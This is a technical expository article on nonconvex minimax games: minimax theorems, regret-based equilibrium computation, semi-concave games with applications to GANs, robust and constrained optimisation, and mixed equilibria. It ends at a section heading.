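# Minimax games without convexity: which conditions make equilibria efficient to find

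## Minimax games and what convexity guarantees

A minimax game is a two-player zero-sum game. One player chooses x from a set X and the other chooses y from a set Y. The x-player then loses f(x, y) and the y-player wins the same amount, so the x-player tries to minimise f and the y-player tries to maximise it. The theory began in 1928, when John von Neumann proved a theorem about when such games have a solution. Minimax games are now also used in optimisation, economics and control, and in machine learning, where researchers minimise a training objective over one group of parameters and maximise it over another.

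Most of the classical theory assumes that the game is convex-concave, meaning that f is convex in x for every fixed y and concave in y for every fixed x. A function is convex if the line segment joining any two points of its graph never dips below the graph, and concave if the segment never rises above it. In a convex-concave game, under some mild conditions on X and Y, an equilibrium exists and simple methods find it quickly. Objectives built from neural networks are rarely convex-concave, which raises the question of how much weaker a condition would suffice.

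### Two games from machine learning

A generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator, with parameters x, turns random noise z into artificial samples G_x(z), for instance pictures. The discriminator, with parameters y, takes a sample s and returns a number D_y(s) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that s is real. In the notation used here, the objective that appears in Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2017), in *An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks*, is

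f(x, y) = ½ E[log D_y(s)] + ½ E[log(1 − D_y(G_x(z)))],

where the first average runs over real data and the second over noise. The y-player raises f by telling real samples from fakes, and the x-player lowers it by producing fakes that pass for real. Practitioners often give the generator a different loss, one with stronger gradients early in training. The game then stops being zero-sum, although, as Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out, its stationary points stay the same.

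The other example is adversarial training. An image classifier can fail on a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training the classifier against the worst perturbation in an allowed set S, such as all perturbations that change each pixel by no more than a fixed amount. The vector x contains the network weights, y contains one perturbation per training image, and f is the average classification loss on the perturbed images. The problem is nonconvex in the weights and nonconcave in the perturbations.

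Both games have an order of play. The designer fixes a generator or a classifier, and the opponent answers it. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, stress this because much earlier work had treated the two players as moving at once. For a player who moves first, what matters is the value function,

Φ(x) = max_y f(x, y),

the cost of x against the best reply. The y-player has a counterpart, the dual function h(y) = min_x f(x, y), which is the amount that y guarantees whatever x does.

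### Equilibrium, duality gap and cost

For every pair (x, y), h(y) ≤ f(x, y) ≤ Φ(x). Taking the best y on the left and the best x on the right gives

max_y min_x f(x, y) ≤ min_x max_y f(x, y),

or max-min ≤ min-max for short. Moving second never hurts. Whether it helps depends on f.

A pure equilibrium, also called a saddle point, is a pair (x*, y*) from which neither player gains by changing its choice alone:

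f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for all x and y.

The duality gap Φ(x) − h(y) measures how far a pair (x, y) is from equilibrium. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) write it as the sum of two nonnegative terms. The first, Φ(x) − f(x, y), is the most the y-player could gain by deviating, and the second, f(x, y) − h(y), is the most the x-player could gain. The gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium, and a pair whose gap is at most ε is an ε-equilibrium. If min-max exceeds max-min, every pair has a gap at least as large as the difference, so no pure equilibrium exists.

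Randomising can remove that difference. Grnarova and colleagues use the example of rock-paper-scissors, with a loss of 1 for a defeat, 0 for a draw and −1 for a win. If the x-player must commit to one move, the opponent can reply with the move that beats it, and the x-player loses 1. If the x-player instead plays each move with probability one third, its average loss is 0 whatever the opponent does. In a mixed equilibrium, each player chooses a probability distribution over its options, and neither can improve its expected result by changing its distribution alone. A mixed equilibrium exists whenever f is continuous and both sets are compact (closed and bounded, in finite dimensions).

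The work needed to find any of these is usually measured in first-order queries, each of which gives the algorithm the value of f and its gradient at a point it chooses. No number of queries would suffice if f could jump arbitrarily between queried points, so the standard assumptions limit how fast f can change. A function is G-Lipschitz if moving a distance d changes its value by at most Gd, and L-smooth if moving a distance d changes its gradient by at most Ld.

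The simplest method that uses such queries is gradient descent-ascent (GDA). With a step size η, it repeats

x_{t+1} = x_t − η ∇_x f(x_t, y_t),  y_{t+1} = y_t + η ∇_y f(x_t, y_t),

and moves any point that leaves X or Y back to the nearest allowed one. In this simultaneous version both players react to the same old pair. In the alternating version the y-player reacts to the new x_{t+1}.

### The minimax theorems

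Von Neumann's theorem concerns games like rock-paper-scissors. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, recalls it as saying that if X and Y are simplexes (sets of probability vectors over finitely many options) and f is bilinear (linear in each argument when the other is fixed), then f has a saddle point. Since expected loss is bilinear in the two probability vectors, every finite zero-sum game has a mixed equilibrium. Sources disagree about how much von Neumann proved in 1928. Kindler and Trost (1989), in *Minimax Theorems for Interval Spaces*, credit the same paper with a stronger result, for continuous functions on simplexes that are only quasi-convex in one variable and quasi-concave in the other.

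Quasi-convexity in x requires that, for every level c and every fixed y, the set of x with f(x, y) ≤ c is convex. Quasi-concavity in y requires that, for every c and every fixed x, the set of y with f(x, y) ≥ c is convex. Sion proved that max-min = min-max on any compact convex sets if f has both properties and is continuous in a one-sided sense in each variable, meaning that it does not jump upward at a limit in x or downward at a limit in y. Convex-concave continuous functions are a special case. A corollary preserves the equality when only one of the two sets is compact, but an equilibrium may then not exist. For example, if f(x, y) = e^x and x ranges over the whole real line, max-min and min-max both equal 0 as limits, but there is no equilibrium because the x-player can always reduce f by decreasing x.

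The continuity condition cannot simply be dropped. Sion gives a game on [0, 1] × [0, 1] in which f is 0 when x = 0 and y < ½, or when x = 1 and y ≥ ½, and is 1 everywhere else. The x-player can always reach 0 by picking the right endpoint after seeing y, but always ends up with 1 when committing first. The two values therefore differ even though both shape conditions hold.

Sion's condition is enough to make the min-max and max-min values equal, but it is too weak for most algorithms. For example, f(x, y) = x³ on [−1, 1] does not depend on y and is quasi-convex in x, but gradient descent with small steps from x = 1 converges to x = 0, where the slope is zero, instead of the minimum at x = −1. Convexity rules this out and also makes every local minimum global. If some point had a lower value than a local minimum x*, then every point on the segment between them would too, including points arbitrarily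 close to x*, which is a contradiction. Applying this argument to each player in turn shows that every local equilibrium of a convex-concave game is global.

Suppose X and Y have diameter at most D and both partial gradients have norm at most ε at (x, y). Convexity bounds the x-player's possible gain from deviating by εD, and concavity gives the same bound for the y-player, so the duality gap is at most 2εD. An algorithm can therefore certify that (x, y) is nearly an equilibrium by querying that point alone, without searching the rest of X and Y.

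### Low regret leads to equilibrium

Convexity also makes ordinary learning a method for solving games. Suppose the players play T rounds, choosing x_t and y_t in round t. A player's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight, and its average regret is its regret divided by T. The two players' average regrets are ε_x and ε_y, and the averages of their choices are x̄ and ȳ.

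The x-player's regret, followed by concavity in y, gives

(1/T) Σ f(x_t, y_t) = min_x (1/T) Σ f(x, y_t) + ε_x ≤ min_x f(x, ȳ) + ε_x = h(ȳ) + ε_x.

The y-player's regret, followed by convexity in x, gives

(1/T) Σ f(x_t, y_t) = max_y (1/T) Σ f(x_t, y) − ε_y ≥ max_y f(x̄, y) − ε_y = Φ(x̄) − ε_y.

Together these yield Φ(x̄) − h(ȳ) ≤ ε_x + ε_y, which completes the proof: the averages form an approximate equilibrium whose error is at most the sum of the average regrets. *Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games* (Abernethy, Lai and colleagues, 2018) states the result in this form, with the option of weighting some rounds more than others.

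This argument also proves the minimax theorem, since it doesn't assume that min-max equals max-min but derives the equality from the existence of algorithms for both players whose average regret tends to zero. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, found this proof for matrix games, and Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights*, developed it with bounds that hold for any opponent and any finite number of rounds. Their learner keeps a weight on each of its n options, plays them in proportion to the weights, and after each round shrinks each weight according to how badly that option would have done. With losses between 0 and 1, its average regret after T rounds is at most √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T. For a thousand options and ten thousand rounds, this bound is less than 0.04.

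Gradient steps also work. The lecture notes *Game-theoretic View on GAN Dynamics* (Daskalakis, Feng and colleagues, 2018) state without proof that, for convex Lipschitz losses on a bounded set, a family of learning rules that includes a form of gradient descent has average regret at most of order 1/√T. Averaging the iterates of GDA therefore produces an ε-equilibrium after order 1/ε² queries. The extragradient method reduces this to order 1/ε when f is smooth, by taking a trial step, computing the gradient there, and using that gradient to move from the original point. Nan and colleagues proved that on bilinear games, alternating the players' updates is enough to achieve the faster rate, if the game has an equilibrium in which every option has positive probability.

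This argument uses convexity twice. Each player faces a sequence of convex problems, so achieving low regret takes little computation, and a single averaged point can replace the whole list of a player's past choices. Both properties can fail when a player's problem is nonconvex. For example, averaging the weights of two good generators may well give a network that generates nothing sensible.

### A method can fail where the condition holds

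Let f(x, y) = xy, with both variables free to range over the real line. The game is convex-concave, since f is linear in each variable, and its only equilibrium is the origin. Simultaneous GDA computes

x_{t+1} = x_t − ηy_t,  y_{t+1} = y_t + ηx_t,

and squaring and adding the two gives x_{t+1}² + y_{t+1}² = (1 + η²)(x_t² + y_t²). The iterates spiral outwards. At η = 0.1 each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1.01, so after a thousand steps the pair is about 145 times as far away as at the start. A smaller step only slows the spiral.

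Gidel and colleagues showed that with simultaneous updates, the average of the iterates diverges here too. With alternating updates, the iterates keep circling the origin at a bounded distance, and their average converges at rate 1/t. Daskalakis and colleagues illustrate the spiral with a picture in which the average stays close to the solution, but on an unbounded plane this is safe to rely on only for alternating updates. The divergence doesn't contradict the regret theorem, because gradient descent has low regret only when the gradients stay bounded, and along the spiral they grow with the distance from the origin. If the same game is confined to the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], the averages converge again with suitable step sizes, while the iterates keep cycling within the square.

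None of this is a defect of the game. The extragradient method, which differs from GDA by one extra query per step, multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴ and so converges for any η below 1. Even GDA itself can be made to work. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, proved that it fails on bilinear games whenever the step sizes are non-negative, or equal for both players, or constant over time, and that it converges with a schedule that avoids all three. On xy the schedule takes two lines to check. First let x step forwards and y backwards, each with step size h:

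x₁ = x₀ − hy₀,  y₁ = y₀ − hx₀.

Then reverse the roles:

x₂ = x₁ + hy₁ = (1 − h²)x₀,  y₂ = y₁ + hx₁ = (1 − h²)y₀.

The first-order movements cancel, leaving a small contraction straight towards the origin. For general smooth convex-concave games, Shugart and Altschuler use a randomised variant of this schedule and match the known convergence rate of the extragradient method. The divergence of plain GDA is therefore weak evidence that a class of games is hard.

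The duality gap is useless for xy on the plane because Φ(x) is infinite for every x other than 0. For unbounded problems, researchers usually measure the size of the gradient instead.

### A game with one concave player

The following game shows what goes wrong when convexity itself is missing. Let

f(x, y) = −(x − y)² on [−1, 1] × [−1, 1].

The y-player raises f by moving closer to x, and the x-player lowers it by moving away. The classical theory requires f to be concave in y for fixed x and convex in x for fixed y. This function meets the first condition, but it is concave in x rather than convex.

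If the y-player knows x, the best reply is y = x, so Φ(x) = 0 for every x and min-max is 0. If the x-player knows y, the best reply is the endpoint farther from y, at distance 1 + |y|, so h(y) = −(1 + |y|)². This is largest at y = 0, so max-min is −1. The two values differ by 1, so there is no pure equilibrium. This also follows directly, because y would have to equal x at an equilibrium, and the x-player could then gain at least 1 by moving to an endpoint. An equilibrium with value −1 does exist if the x-player may randomise between the two endpoints.

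Grnarova and colleagues call a game semi-concave if it is concave in y for every fixed x, with no condition on x. The term has an older, unrelated meaning in analysis, where a function is semi-concave if subtracting a large enough multiple of the squared norm makes it concave, which is true of every smooth function. "Semi-concave" below always has the game-theoretic meaning. Optimisation researchers call this condition nonconvex-concave and usually look for local solutions under it, whereas Grnarova and colleagues look for randomised equilibria.

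Outside the convex-concave class, three questions have largely independent answers: whether a solution exists, whether a method has found a global solution or only a local one, and whether polynomially many queries suffice. "Polynomially many" means a number that grows no faster than a fixed power of the dimension, 1/ε and constants such as G, L and D.

Every continuous game on compact sets has a min-max solution, which is an x that minimises Φ paired with a best reply, but it may have no pure equilibrium. The game −(x − y)² has none. Its Φ is constant, so every x is part of a min-max solution. Even a local pure equilibrium may not exist. Jin and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = sin(x + y). Wherever both partial gradients vanish, this function curves the same way in x and in y, so one player is at its worst nearby choice.

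In a convex-concave game, a point where the gradient vanishes is an equilibrium. Without convexity, this local condition does not guarantee a global equilibrium. For example, the gradient of −(x − y)² vanishes along the entire diagonal x = y. If x starts slightly above y and GDA takes small steps, both variables increase by the same amount each time until x reaches the boundary at 1, and y then converges to 1 as well. The method has converged by any first-order test, but the x-player could still lower f from 0 to −4 by moving to −1. The duality gap at (1, 1) is 4, the largest anywhere on the square.

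Even when an equilibrium is certain to exist, finding it can take too many queries. Let f(x, y) = g(x), where g is any continuous function on a compact set. This game is semi-concave because f is constant, and therefore concave, in y. It has a pure equilibrium at any global minimum of g, but finding one means minimising an arbitrary nonconvex function, which is NP-hard in general.

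## One concave player and randomised play

Letting the x-player randomise is enough to give the running example, −(x − y)², an equilibrium, and the same holds for every semi-concave game in which f is continuous, X is compact, and Y is compact and convex. An algorithm can approach such an equilibrium by alternating gradient steps in y with global minimisation over x. That minimisation can be as hard as any nonconvex problem. Theorists therefore assume an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that returns a global minimum over x, and count how often the algorithm calls it.

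### Why concavity in y is enough

Take two points y and y′ and a weight λ between 0 and 1. The dual function h(y) = min_x f(x, y) satisfies

h(λy + (1 − λ)y′) ≥ min_x [λf(x, y) + (1 − λ)f(x, y′)] ≥ λh(y) + (1 − λ)h(y′).

The first inequality follows from concavity in y. The second holds because choosing a separate x for each term cannot raise the total. So h is concave, however f depends on x. In the running example, h(y) = −(1 + |y|)² = −1 − 2|y| − y², which is concave with a kink at its peak, y = 0.

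To climb a concave function an algorithm needs slopes, and the oracle provides them. Suppose x̂ minimises f(·, y), and let g be the gradient of f in y at (x̂, y). Then for every y′,

h(y′) ≤ f(x̂, y′) ≤ f(x̂, y) + g·(y′ − y) = h(y) + g·(y′ − y).

The right-hand side is a plane that touches the graph of h at y and never falls below it, so its slope g can replace the gradient of h, even where h has a kink. With one oracle call per step, the game becomes a concave maximisation problem in y.

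The peak of h is also the value V of the randomised game. In this game the x-player chooses a distribution μ over X, and F(μ, y) is the average of f(x, y) when x is drawn from μ. F is linear in μ and concave in y, so the game over μ and y is convex-concave, and Sion's theorem gives V = min_μ max_y F = max_y min_μ F. Against a fixed y, no distribution does better than the best single x, so min_μ F(μ, y) = h(y) and V = max_y h(y).

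The y-player never needs to randomise. If it draws y from a distribution with mean ȳ, concavity gives f(x, ȳ) ≥ E f(x, y) for every x, so always playing ȳ does at least as well. This argument does not apply to the x-player, which also cannot work out how to mix from the peak y\* alone, so its mixture has to come from the history of the computation. In the running example, both endpoints are best replies to y\* = 0, but playing either one alone gives Φ = 0 instead of −1.

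### Gradient steps against best replies

Let d be the diameter of Y and let L bound the norm of the gradient in y. In round t, the oracle returns an x_t that minimises f(·, y_t) to within an error ρ. The y-player then takes a gradient step,

y_{t+1} = the point of Y nearest to y_t + ηg_t,  where g_t = ∇_y f(x_t, y_t).

After T rounds the output is the uniform distribution μ over x₁, …, x_T, together with the average ȳ of the y_t.

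The error bound takes a few lines. By the choice of x_t and the concavity of h,

(1/T) Σ f(x_t, y_t) ≤ (1/T) Σ h(y_t) + ρ ≤ h(ȳ) + ρ.

With an exact oracle this is the fact, which Abernethy and colleagues use, that a player who always best-responds has regret of at most zero. For the y-player, moving to the nearest point of Y never increases the distance to another point of Y, so for every y in Y

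‖y_{t+1} − y‖² ≤ ‖y_t − y‖² − 2ηg_t·(y − y_t) + η²L².

Concavity gives f(x_t, y) − f(x_t, y_t) ≤ g_t·(y − y_t). Summing over the rounds, the y-player's regret is at most d²/(2η) + ηL²T/2, which equals Ld√T when η = d/(L√T). Together,

max_y F(μ, y) − h(ȳ) ≤ ρ + Ld/√T.

The left side is the duality gap of the pair (μ, ȳ). With L = d = 1 and an exact oracle, 10,000 rounds reduce it to 0.01.

In the running example the gradient in y is 2(x − y), so L = 4 and d = 2. A run of 100 rounds has step size η = 0.05, so the update is y_{t+1} = 0.9y_t + 0.1x_t. At y₁ = 0 the endpoints tie. If the x-player picks 1, then y₂ = 0.1. The far endpoint is now −1, so x₂ = −1 and y₃ = 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01. The x-player switches back to 1, and y₄ = 0.091. x keeps alternating between 1 and −1 for ever, while y settles into alternating between about 0.053 and −0.053.

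After 100 rounds the x-player has used each endpoint 50 times. Against that half-half mixture, any y earns

−½(1 − y)² − ½(1 + y)² = −1 − y²,

which is at most −1. The mixture is exactly optimal. The average ȳ is about 0.005, so h(ȳ) is about −1.011 and the duality gap is 0.011, far below the 0.8 that the general bound promises. The example also shows why the x-player must keep its choices as a distribution: their average is the point x = 0, which costs 0.

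### When the x-player cannot see the current y

Grnarova and colleagues proved a similar theorem for players who move at the same time. Their x-player follows the leader, which means that it plays whatever would have done best against all the opponent's past choices:

x_t = argmin_x Σ_{s<t} f(x, y_s).

In general, following the leader can produce regret that grows in proportion to T, as the running example shows. Suppose the y-player starts at ½ and then alternates between −1 and 1. The leader is always the endpoint whose sign is opposite to that of the sum of past y's, and y moves to that same endpoint next. The x-player therefore gets 0 in every round from the second on, although sticking to either endpoint would have averaged about −2.

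The y-player in the theorem cannot jump like this. It replaces each past payoff by its linear approximation, with slope g_s, and adds a penalty for size:

y_t = argmax_{y in Y} [Σ_{s<t} g_s·y − (√T/2η₀)‖y‖²],  η₀ = d/(√2 L).

Completing the square shows that y_t is the point of Y nearest to (η₀/√T) Σ_{s<t} g_s. Each new gradient has norm at most L, so it shifts that sum, after scaling, by at most η₀L/√T, and projecting onto Y cannot lengthen the shift. Hence

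‖y_{t+1} − y_t‖ ≤ d/√(2T).

If the origin lies in Y, a standard argument bounds the y-player's regret by √2·Ld√T. Half of this bound comes from the penalty, which is at most √T·d²/(2η₀) = Ld√T/√2. The other half comes from the movement between rounds, which adds at most L·d/√(2T) in each of T rounds.

The new part of the proof bounds the regret of the x-player. Imagine a player with one round of foresight, who plays x_{t+1} in round t. This player has no regret: if its total after T − 1 rounds is no worse than that of any fixed x, then it is no worse than that of x_{T+1}, and in round T it plays x_{T+1} itself. The real x-player's regret is therefore at most

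Σ_{t=1}^{T} [f(x_t, y_t) − f(x_{t+1}, y_t)].

Regrouping the terms so that each bracket contains a single x turns this sum into

f(x₁, y₁) − f(x_{T+1}, y_T) + Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} [f(x_{t+1}, y_{t+1}) − f(x_{t+1}, y_t)].

Inside each bracket only y changes, and by at most d/√(2T), so the bracket is at most Ld/√(2T). If |f| never exceeds C, the first two terms add at most 2C. The x-player's regret is thus at most Ld√T/√2 + 2C. As a function of x, f only needs to be bounded. The x-player's strategy can be unreliable against an opponent who moves erratically, but it works here because y changes slowly.

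Adding the two regrets and dividing by T gives an equilibrium error of at most

(√2 + 1/√2)·Ld/√T + 2C/T ≈ 2.12 Ld/√T + 2C/T.

For L = d = C = 1, this reaches 0.01 after about 45,400 rounds, roughly four and a half times as many as the best-reply scheme needs. Each oracle call also has to minimise a sum over all earlier rounds instead of a single function, so the best-reply scheme is better for someone who only wants to compute an equilibrium. The advantage of following the leader is that the x-player's objective changes slowly. Grnarova and colleagues adapted this idea to deep networks, replacing the oracle with gradient steps against a few stored opponents, but their theorem does not cover that version.

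### How many points the mixture needs

A uniform distribution over 10,000 neural networks is hard to store and harder to use, but much smaller mixtures exist. Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley (1949), in *Games with Continuous, Convex Pay-off*, studied the mirror image of a semi-concave game, where the minimising player has the convex problem and the maximising player has arbitrary options. With the roles exchanged, their theorem implies that if f is continuous and concave in y, X is compact, and Y is compact and convex with dimension n, then the x-player has an optimal mixture of at most n + 1 points. If the optimal choices of y form a set of dimension p, then n − p + 1 points are enough. When X is not compact or f is not continuous in x, mixtures with the same number of points can come arbitrarily close to optimal, but an exactly optimal one may not exist.

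The running example has n = 1 and p = 0, so the bound is two points, and the example does need two. In the game f(x, y) = g(x), every y is optimal, so p = n and a single point, a global minimum of g, is enough.

Smirnov (2018) gives a short proof. It rests on Helly's theorem, by which a family of compact convex sets in n dimensions has a point common to all of them if every n + 1 of them have one. Suppose the x-player must first announce n + 1 options and may then use only those. Let W be the lowest value to which it can hold the opponent:

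W = min over x₁, …, x_{n+1} of max_y min_i f(x_i, y).

Having fewer options cannot help the x-player, so W ≥ V. For each x, the set of y with f(x, y) ≥ W is compact and convex, and by the definition of W any n + 1 of these sets share a point. By Helly's theorem, some y\* lies in all of them. Then h(y\*) ≥ W, so V ≥ W and therefore V = W. Some n + 1 options are therefore as good for the x-player as the whole of X, and Sion's theorem, applied to the game restricted to them, gives the probabilities for choosing among them.

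Quasi-concavity is not enough here, although it was for Sion's theorem. In an example equivalent to one of Smirnov's, the x-player chooses −1 or 1, the y-player chooses any y in [−1, 1], and f(x, y) = (x − y)². For each x, f is monotone in y and so quasi-concave. The y-player's best single choice is y = 0, which guarantees 1, but tossing a coin between −1 and 1 gives 2 on average against either x. The averaging argument fails because a sum of quasi-concave functions need not be quasi-concave.

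The small mixtures are useful in constrained optimisation, for example. Minimising g₀(x) subject to g_i(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m can be treated as the game f(x, y) = g₀(x) + Σ y_i g_i(x), in which the y-player chooses a nonnegative multiplier y_i for each constraint. This f is linear in y however irregular the g_i are. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, solve the game with gradient steps for y and an oracle that minimises over x to within ρ. If the multipliers sum to at most R and the gradient in y has norm at most B, the error after T rounds is at most ρ + RB√(2/T). They then show how to reduce the resulting T models to at most m + 1 without making the mixture worse, so a classifier trained under three fairness constraints would need no more than four networks. The mixture satisfies each constraint on average over the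 random draw, up to a small error, but any one of the four networks may violate a constraint badly.

### Discriminators that keep the game concave

The GAN objective is semi-concave if the discriminator has a single layer with a sigmoid output, D_y(s) = 1/(1 + exp(−y·s)). Grnarova and colleagues proved this for any generator at all. Substituting D_y into the objective gives

log D_y(s) = −log(1 + exp(−y·s)),  log(1 − D_y(s)) = −log(1 + exp(y·s)).

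Both terms have the form q(a) = −log(1 + exp(−a)), with a = y·s in one and a = −y·s in the other. The second derivative of q is −eᵃ/(1 + eᵃ)², which is always negative, so q is concave. Since a is linear in y, each term is concave in y, and so is its average over samples. The generator only determines the samples s = G_x(z), which are fixed vectors for a fixed x. The same proof works if the Gaussian cumulative distribution function replaces the sigmoid.

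The constants are manageable too. Since the slope of q lies between 0 and 1, L ≤ S when the samples have norm at most S. If the weights y have norm at most r, then d = 2r, and the best-reply scheme reaches error ε within (2rS/ε)² rounds. For scores y·s between −10 and 10 and ε = 0.1, that is at most 40,000 oracle calls.

But this game is easy for the generator. Setting y = 0 gives D = ½ on every sample and f = −log 2, so no generator can push Φ below −log 2. At y = 0 the gradient of f in y is a quarter of the difference between the mean real sample and the mean generated one. If the means agree, the gradient is zero, so concavity makes y = 0 a global best reply and the generator is optimal. Even a network that produced the average training picture every time would be optimal. *Instability and Local Minima in GAN Training with Kernel Discriminators* (2022) reports consistent results in two-dimensional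 tests, where training against network discriminators of one or two layers barely moved the generated distribution towards the real one.

Replacing y·s with y·φ(s), where φ maps each sample to features chosen in advance, can strengthen the discriminator while keeping f concave in y. The generator must then match the mean of every feature. A kernel discriminator uses a feature space that may have infinitely many dimensions. The kernel k(s, s′) is the inner product φ(s)·φ(s′) in that space, and the discriminator's score is linear in its weight vector. In the version that *Local Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) analyses, the discriminator chooses a weight vector of norm at most 1 to maximise the difference between its mean scores on real and generated samples. This objective is linear in the weight vector, and therefore concave. With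 a Gaussian kernel, only identical distributions have identical feature means, so the generator can no longer succeed by producing only the average picture.

Kernel discriminators therefore satisfy the condition as long as the kernel is fixed. The error bounds above still apply because they depend on L and d, not on the dimension n, but the limit of n + 1 points is no longer finite when n is infinite. *KGAN* (2017) makes the dimension finite again by approximating the kernel with random features. If a penalty on the squared norm replaces the limit of 1 on the norm, the best discriminator has a closed form, which *A Mathematical Framework for Learning Probability Distributions* (2022) uses, and this removes the y-player from the problem. The remaining problem is convex in the generated distribution but, for a neural generator, not in the parameters x.

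Fixed features work less well on images. In *Online Kernel based Generative Adversarial Networks*, Youn, Choe and colleagues (2020) trained a kernel discriminator with a hinge loss, which makes the discriminator's problem convex. The method did well on two-dimensional data but struggled to produce good images until they passed the samples through a neural encoder, trained along with the rest. When the y-player also controls the encoder's weights, its problem is nonconcave again.

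### What the oracle has to do

The oracle in Grnarova and colleagues' theorem must find generator weights that globally minimise a sum of generator losses, one for each past discriminator. No known method does this efficiently for neural networks, and the task is intractable in general. A better algorithm could not avoid this difficulty, because semi-concave games include f(x, y) = g(x), where any mixture with duality gap ε has an average g within ε of the global minimum. The theorem is best read as a reduction showing that, with one concave player, finding an equilibrium is about as hard as ordinary nonconvex minimisation. By contrast, Grnarova and colleagues note that in general games an efficient oracle is not enough to make finding an equilibrium tractable.

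In a GAN, the generator's loss against fixed discriminators is an average over z of a function of the output G_x(z). This average is lowest when every z maps to the single most convincing sample. A sufficiently flexible generator that is optimised exactly therefore collapses to one point in each round, and all the variety in the final output comes from mixing over rounds.

In practice the oracle is approximate. An additive error ρ simply adds ρ to the duality gap. Approximation algorithms more often come with a factor α, meaning that they return a point whose loss is at most α times the minimum. Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, showed that this factor carries over as well. They take m loss functions with values in [0, 1] and look for an x whose worst loss is small. The y-player chooses weights over the m losses by the multiplicative rule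 of Freund and Schapire, and the x-player calls the oracle on the weighted sum. If τ is the min-max value over single points and ε_y is the y-player's average regret, then

τ ≥ (1/T) Σ min_x f(x, y_t) ≥ (1/αT) Σ f(x_t, y_t) ≥ (1/α)[max_y F(μ, y) − ε_y].

Rearranging shows that the worst expected loss of the mixture is at most ατ + √(2 log m/T). An appendix extends the result to any f that is concave and 1-Lipschitz in y. This version uses gradient steps instead of the multiplicative rule, and its bound has an extra term of √(2/T) times the largest norm in Y. Since α multiplies the loss, the result makes sense only for nonnegative f.

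Some problems have an oracle with a proven factor. One is choosing k people in a social network so that a message starting from them spreads as widely as possible. A greedy algorithm, which at each step adds the person who increases the spread most, reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible spread. If the true network is one of m candidates, a mixture of greedy solutions gets close to 63 per cent of the best guaranteed spread. Chen and colleagues proved that finding a single set with a comparable guarantee, instead of a mixture, is NP-hard. They also showed that near-optimal single solutions can be NP-hard to find even when all the losses are linear and the oracle is exact.

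No approximation factor has been proven for neural networks, and Chen and colleagues assume that stochastic gradient descent achieves one. They trained networks with one hidden layer for 50 rounds to read handwritten digits under four kinds of image corruption. With their better training method, the worst-case loss of a network drawn at random from the mixture was between 1.25 and 1.31, depending on the set of corruptions. Averaging the predictions of all 50 networks reduced it to between 0.19 and 0.34. The theorem does not explain most of this improvement, because it guarantees only that averaging is no worse than drawing at random when the loss is convex in the prediction.

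A mixture of predictors can be turned into a single predictor by averaging their predictions. Image generators need a different method, because the average of two pictures usually doesn't depict anything. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the standard construction, in which a larger network uses part of the random input z to select one of the component generators and feeds it the rest. This network plays the mixed strategy exactly. *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (2026) avoids the need for such a construction by assuming that each player's class of functions contains all averages of its members. Its algorithm finds an approximate saddle point in polynomial time, given best-response oracles for both players and a payoff that is convex-concave in the functions' outputs.

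*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) uses the best-reply scheme to look for a manageable change to a loan application, rejected by a lender's model, that n equally accurate models would all accept. The x-player picks the change and the y-player puts weights on the models. For losses between 0 and B, the duality gap after T rounds is at most 2B√(ln n/T) plus the average oracle error. With 20 models and B = 1, about 1,200 rounds bring the first term down to 0.1. Whether the oracle error can be bounded depends on the type of model. For decision trees, a mixed-integer solver returns a feasible change and a proven lower bound on the best possible loss. The oracle error is at most the difference between the loss of that change and the lower bound, even if the solver stops early. For neural networks, Jabbari uses a local solver, which gives no such bound, and evaluates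 the results experimentally.

A rejected applicant needs one definite recommendation, so for trees Jabbari returns the single candidate with the smallest worst-case loss and compares that loss with the solver's lower bounds. Each of these is a lower bound on h(y_t) for some y_t, so none can exceed the mixed value V. If the best single choice has a worst-case loss above V, the comparison can never certify it as optimal, however long the algorithm runs. In the running example, the best single x has a worst-case loss of 0, but none of these lower bounds can exceed −1.

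## Randomised equilibria when neither player has convexity

In a semi-concave game only the x-player needs to randomise, because concavity lets the y-player replace any mixture with its mean. When f is not concave in y either, both players may have to mix. The function sin(x + y), which Jin and colleagues used as a game without even a local pure equilibrium, shows how this works on the square [0, 2π] × [0, 2π]. Whoever moves second can steer x + y to any angle, so min-max is 1 and max-min is −1. But if the x-player tosses a fair coin between 0 and π, the y-player gets

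½ sin y + ½ sin(y + π) = 0

whatever it does. The same coin protects the y-player, so the two coin tosses form a mixed equilibrium with value 0.

### Why an equilibrium always exists

Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that every continuous f on compact sets has a mixed equilibrium. Let F(μ, ν) be the average of f(x, y) when x and y are drawn independently from distributions μ over X and ν over Y. F is linear in μ, as in the semi-concave case, and randomising y makes it linear in ν too, however irregular f is.

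The distributions over a compact set form a convex set. This set is also compact if we define two distributions as close when continuous functions have nearly the same averages under both. F is continuous under this definition of closeness, so Sion's theorem applies.

Randomising makes the problem much larger. Even when X is an interval, a distribution over it has infinitely many degrees of freedom. Restricting both players to grids makes the game finite, but a grid with spacing 0.01 on a ten-dimensional unit cube has about 10²⁰ points.

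### How many points are enough

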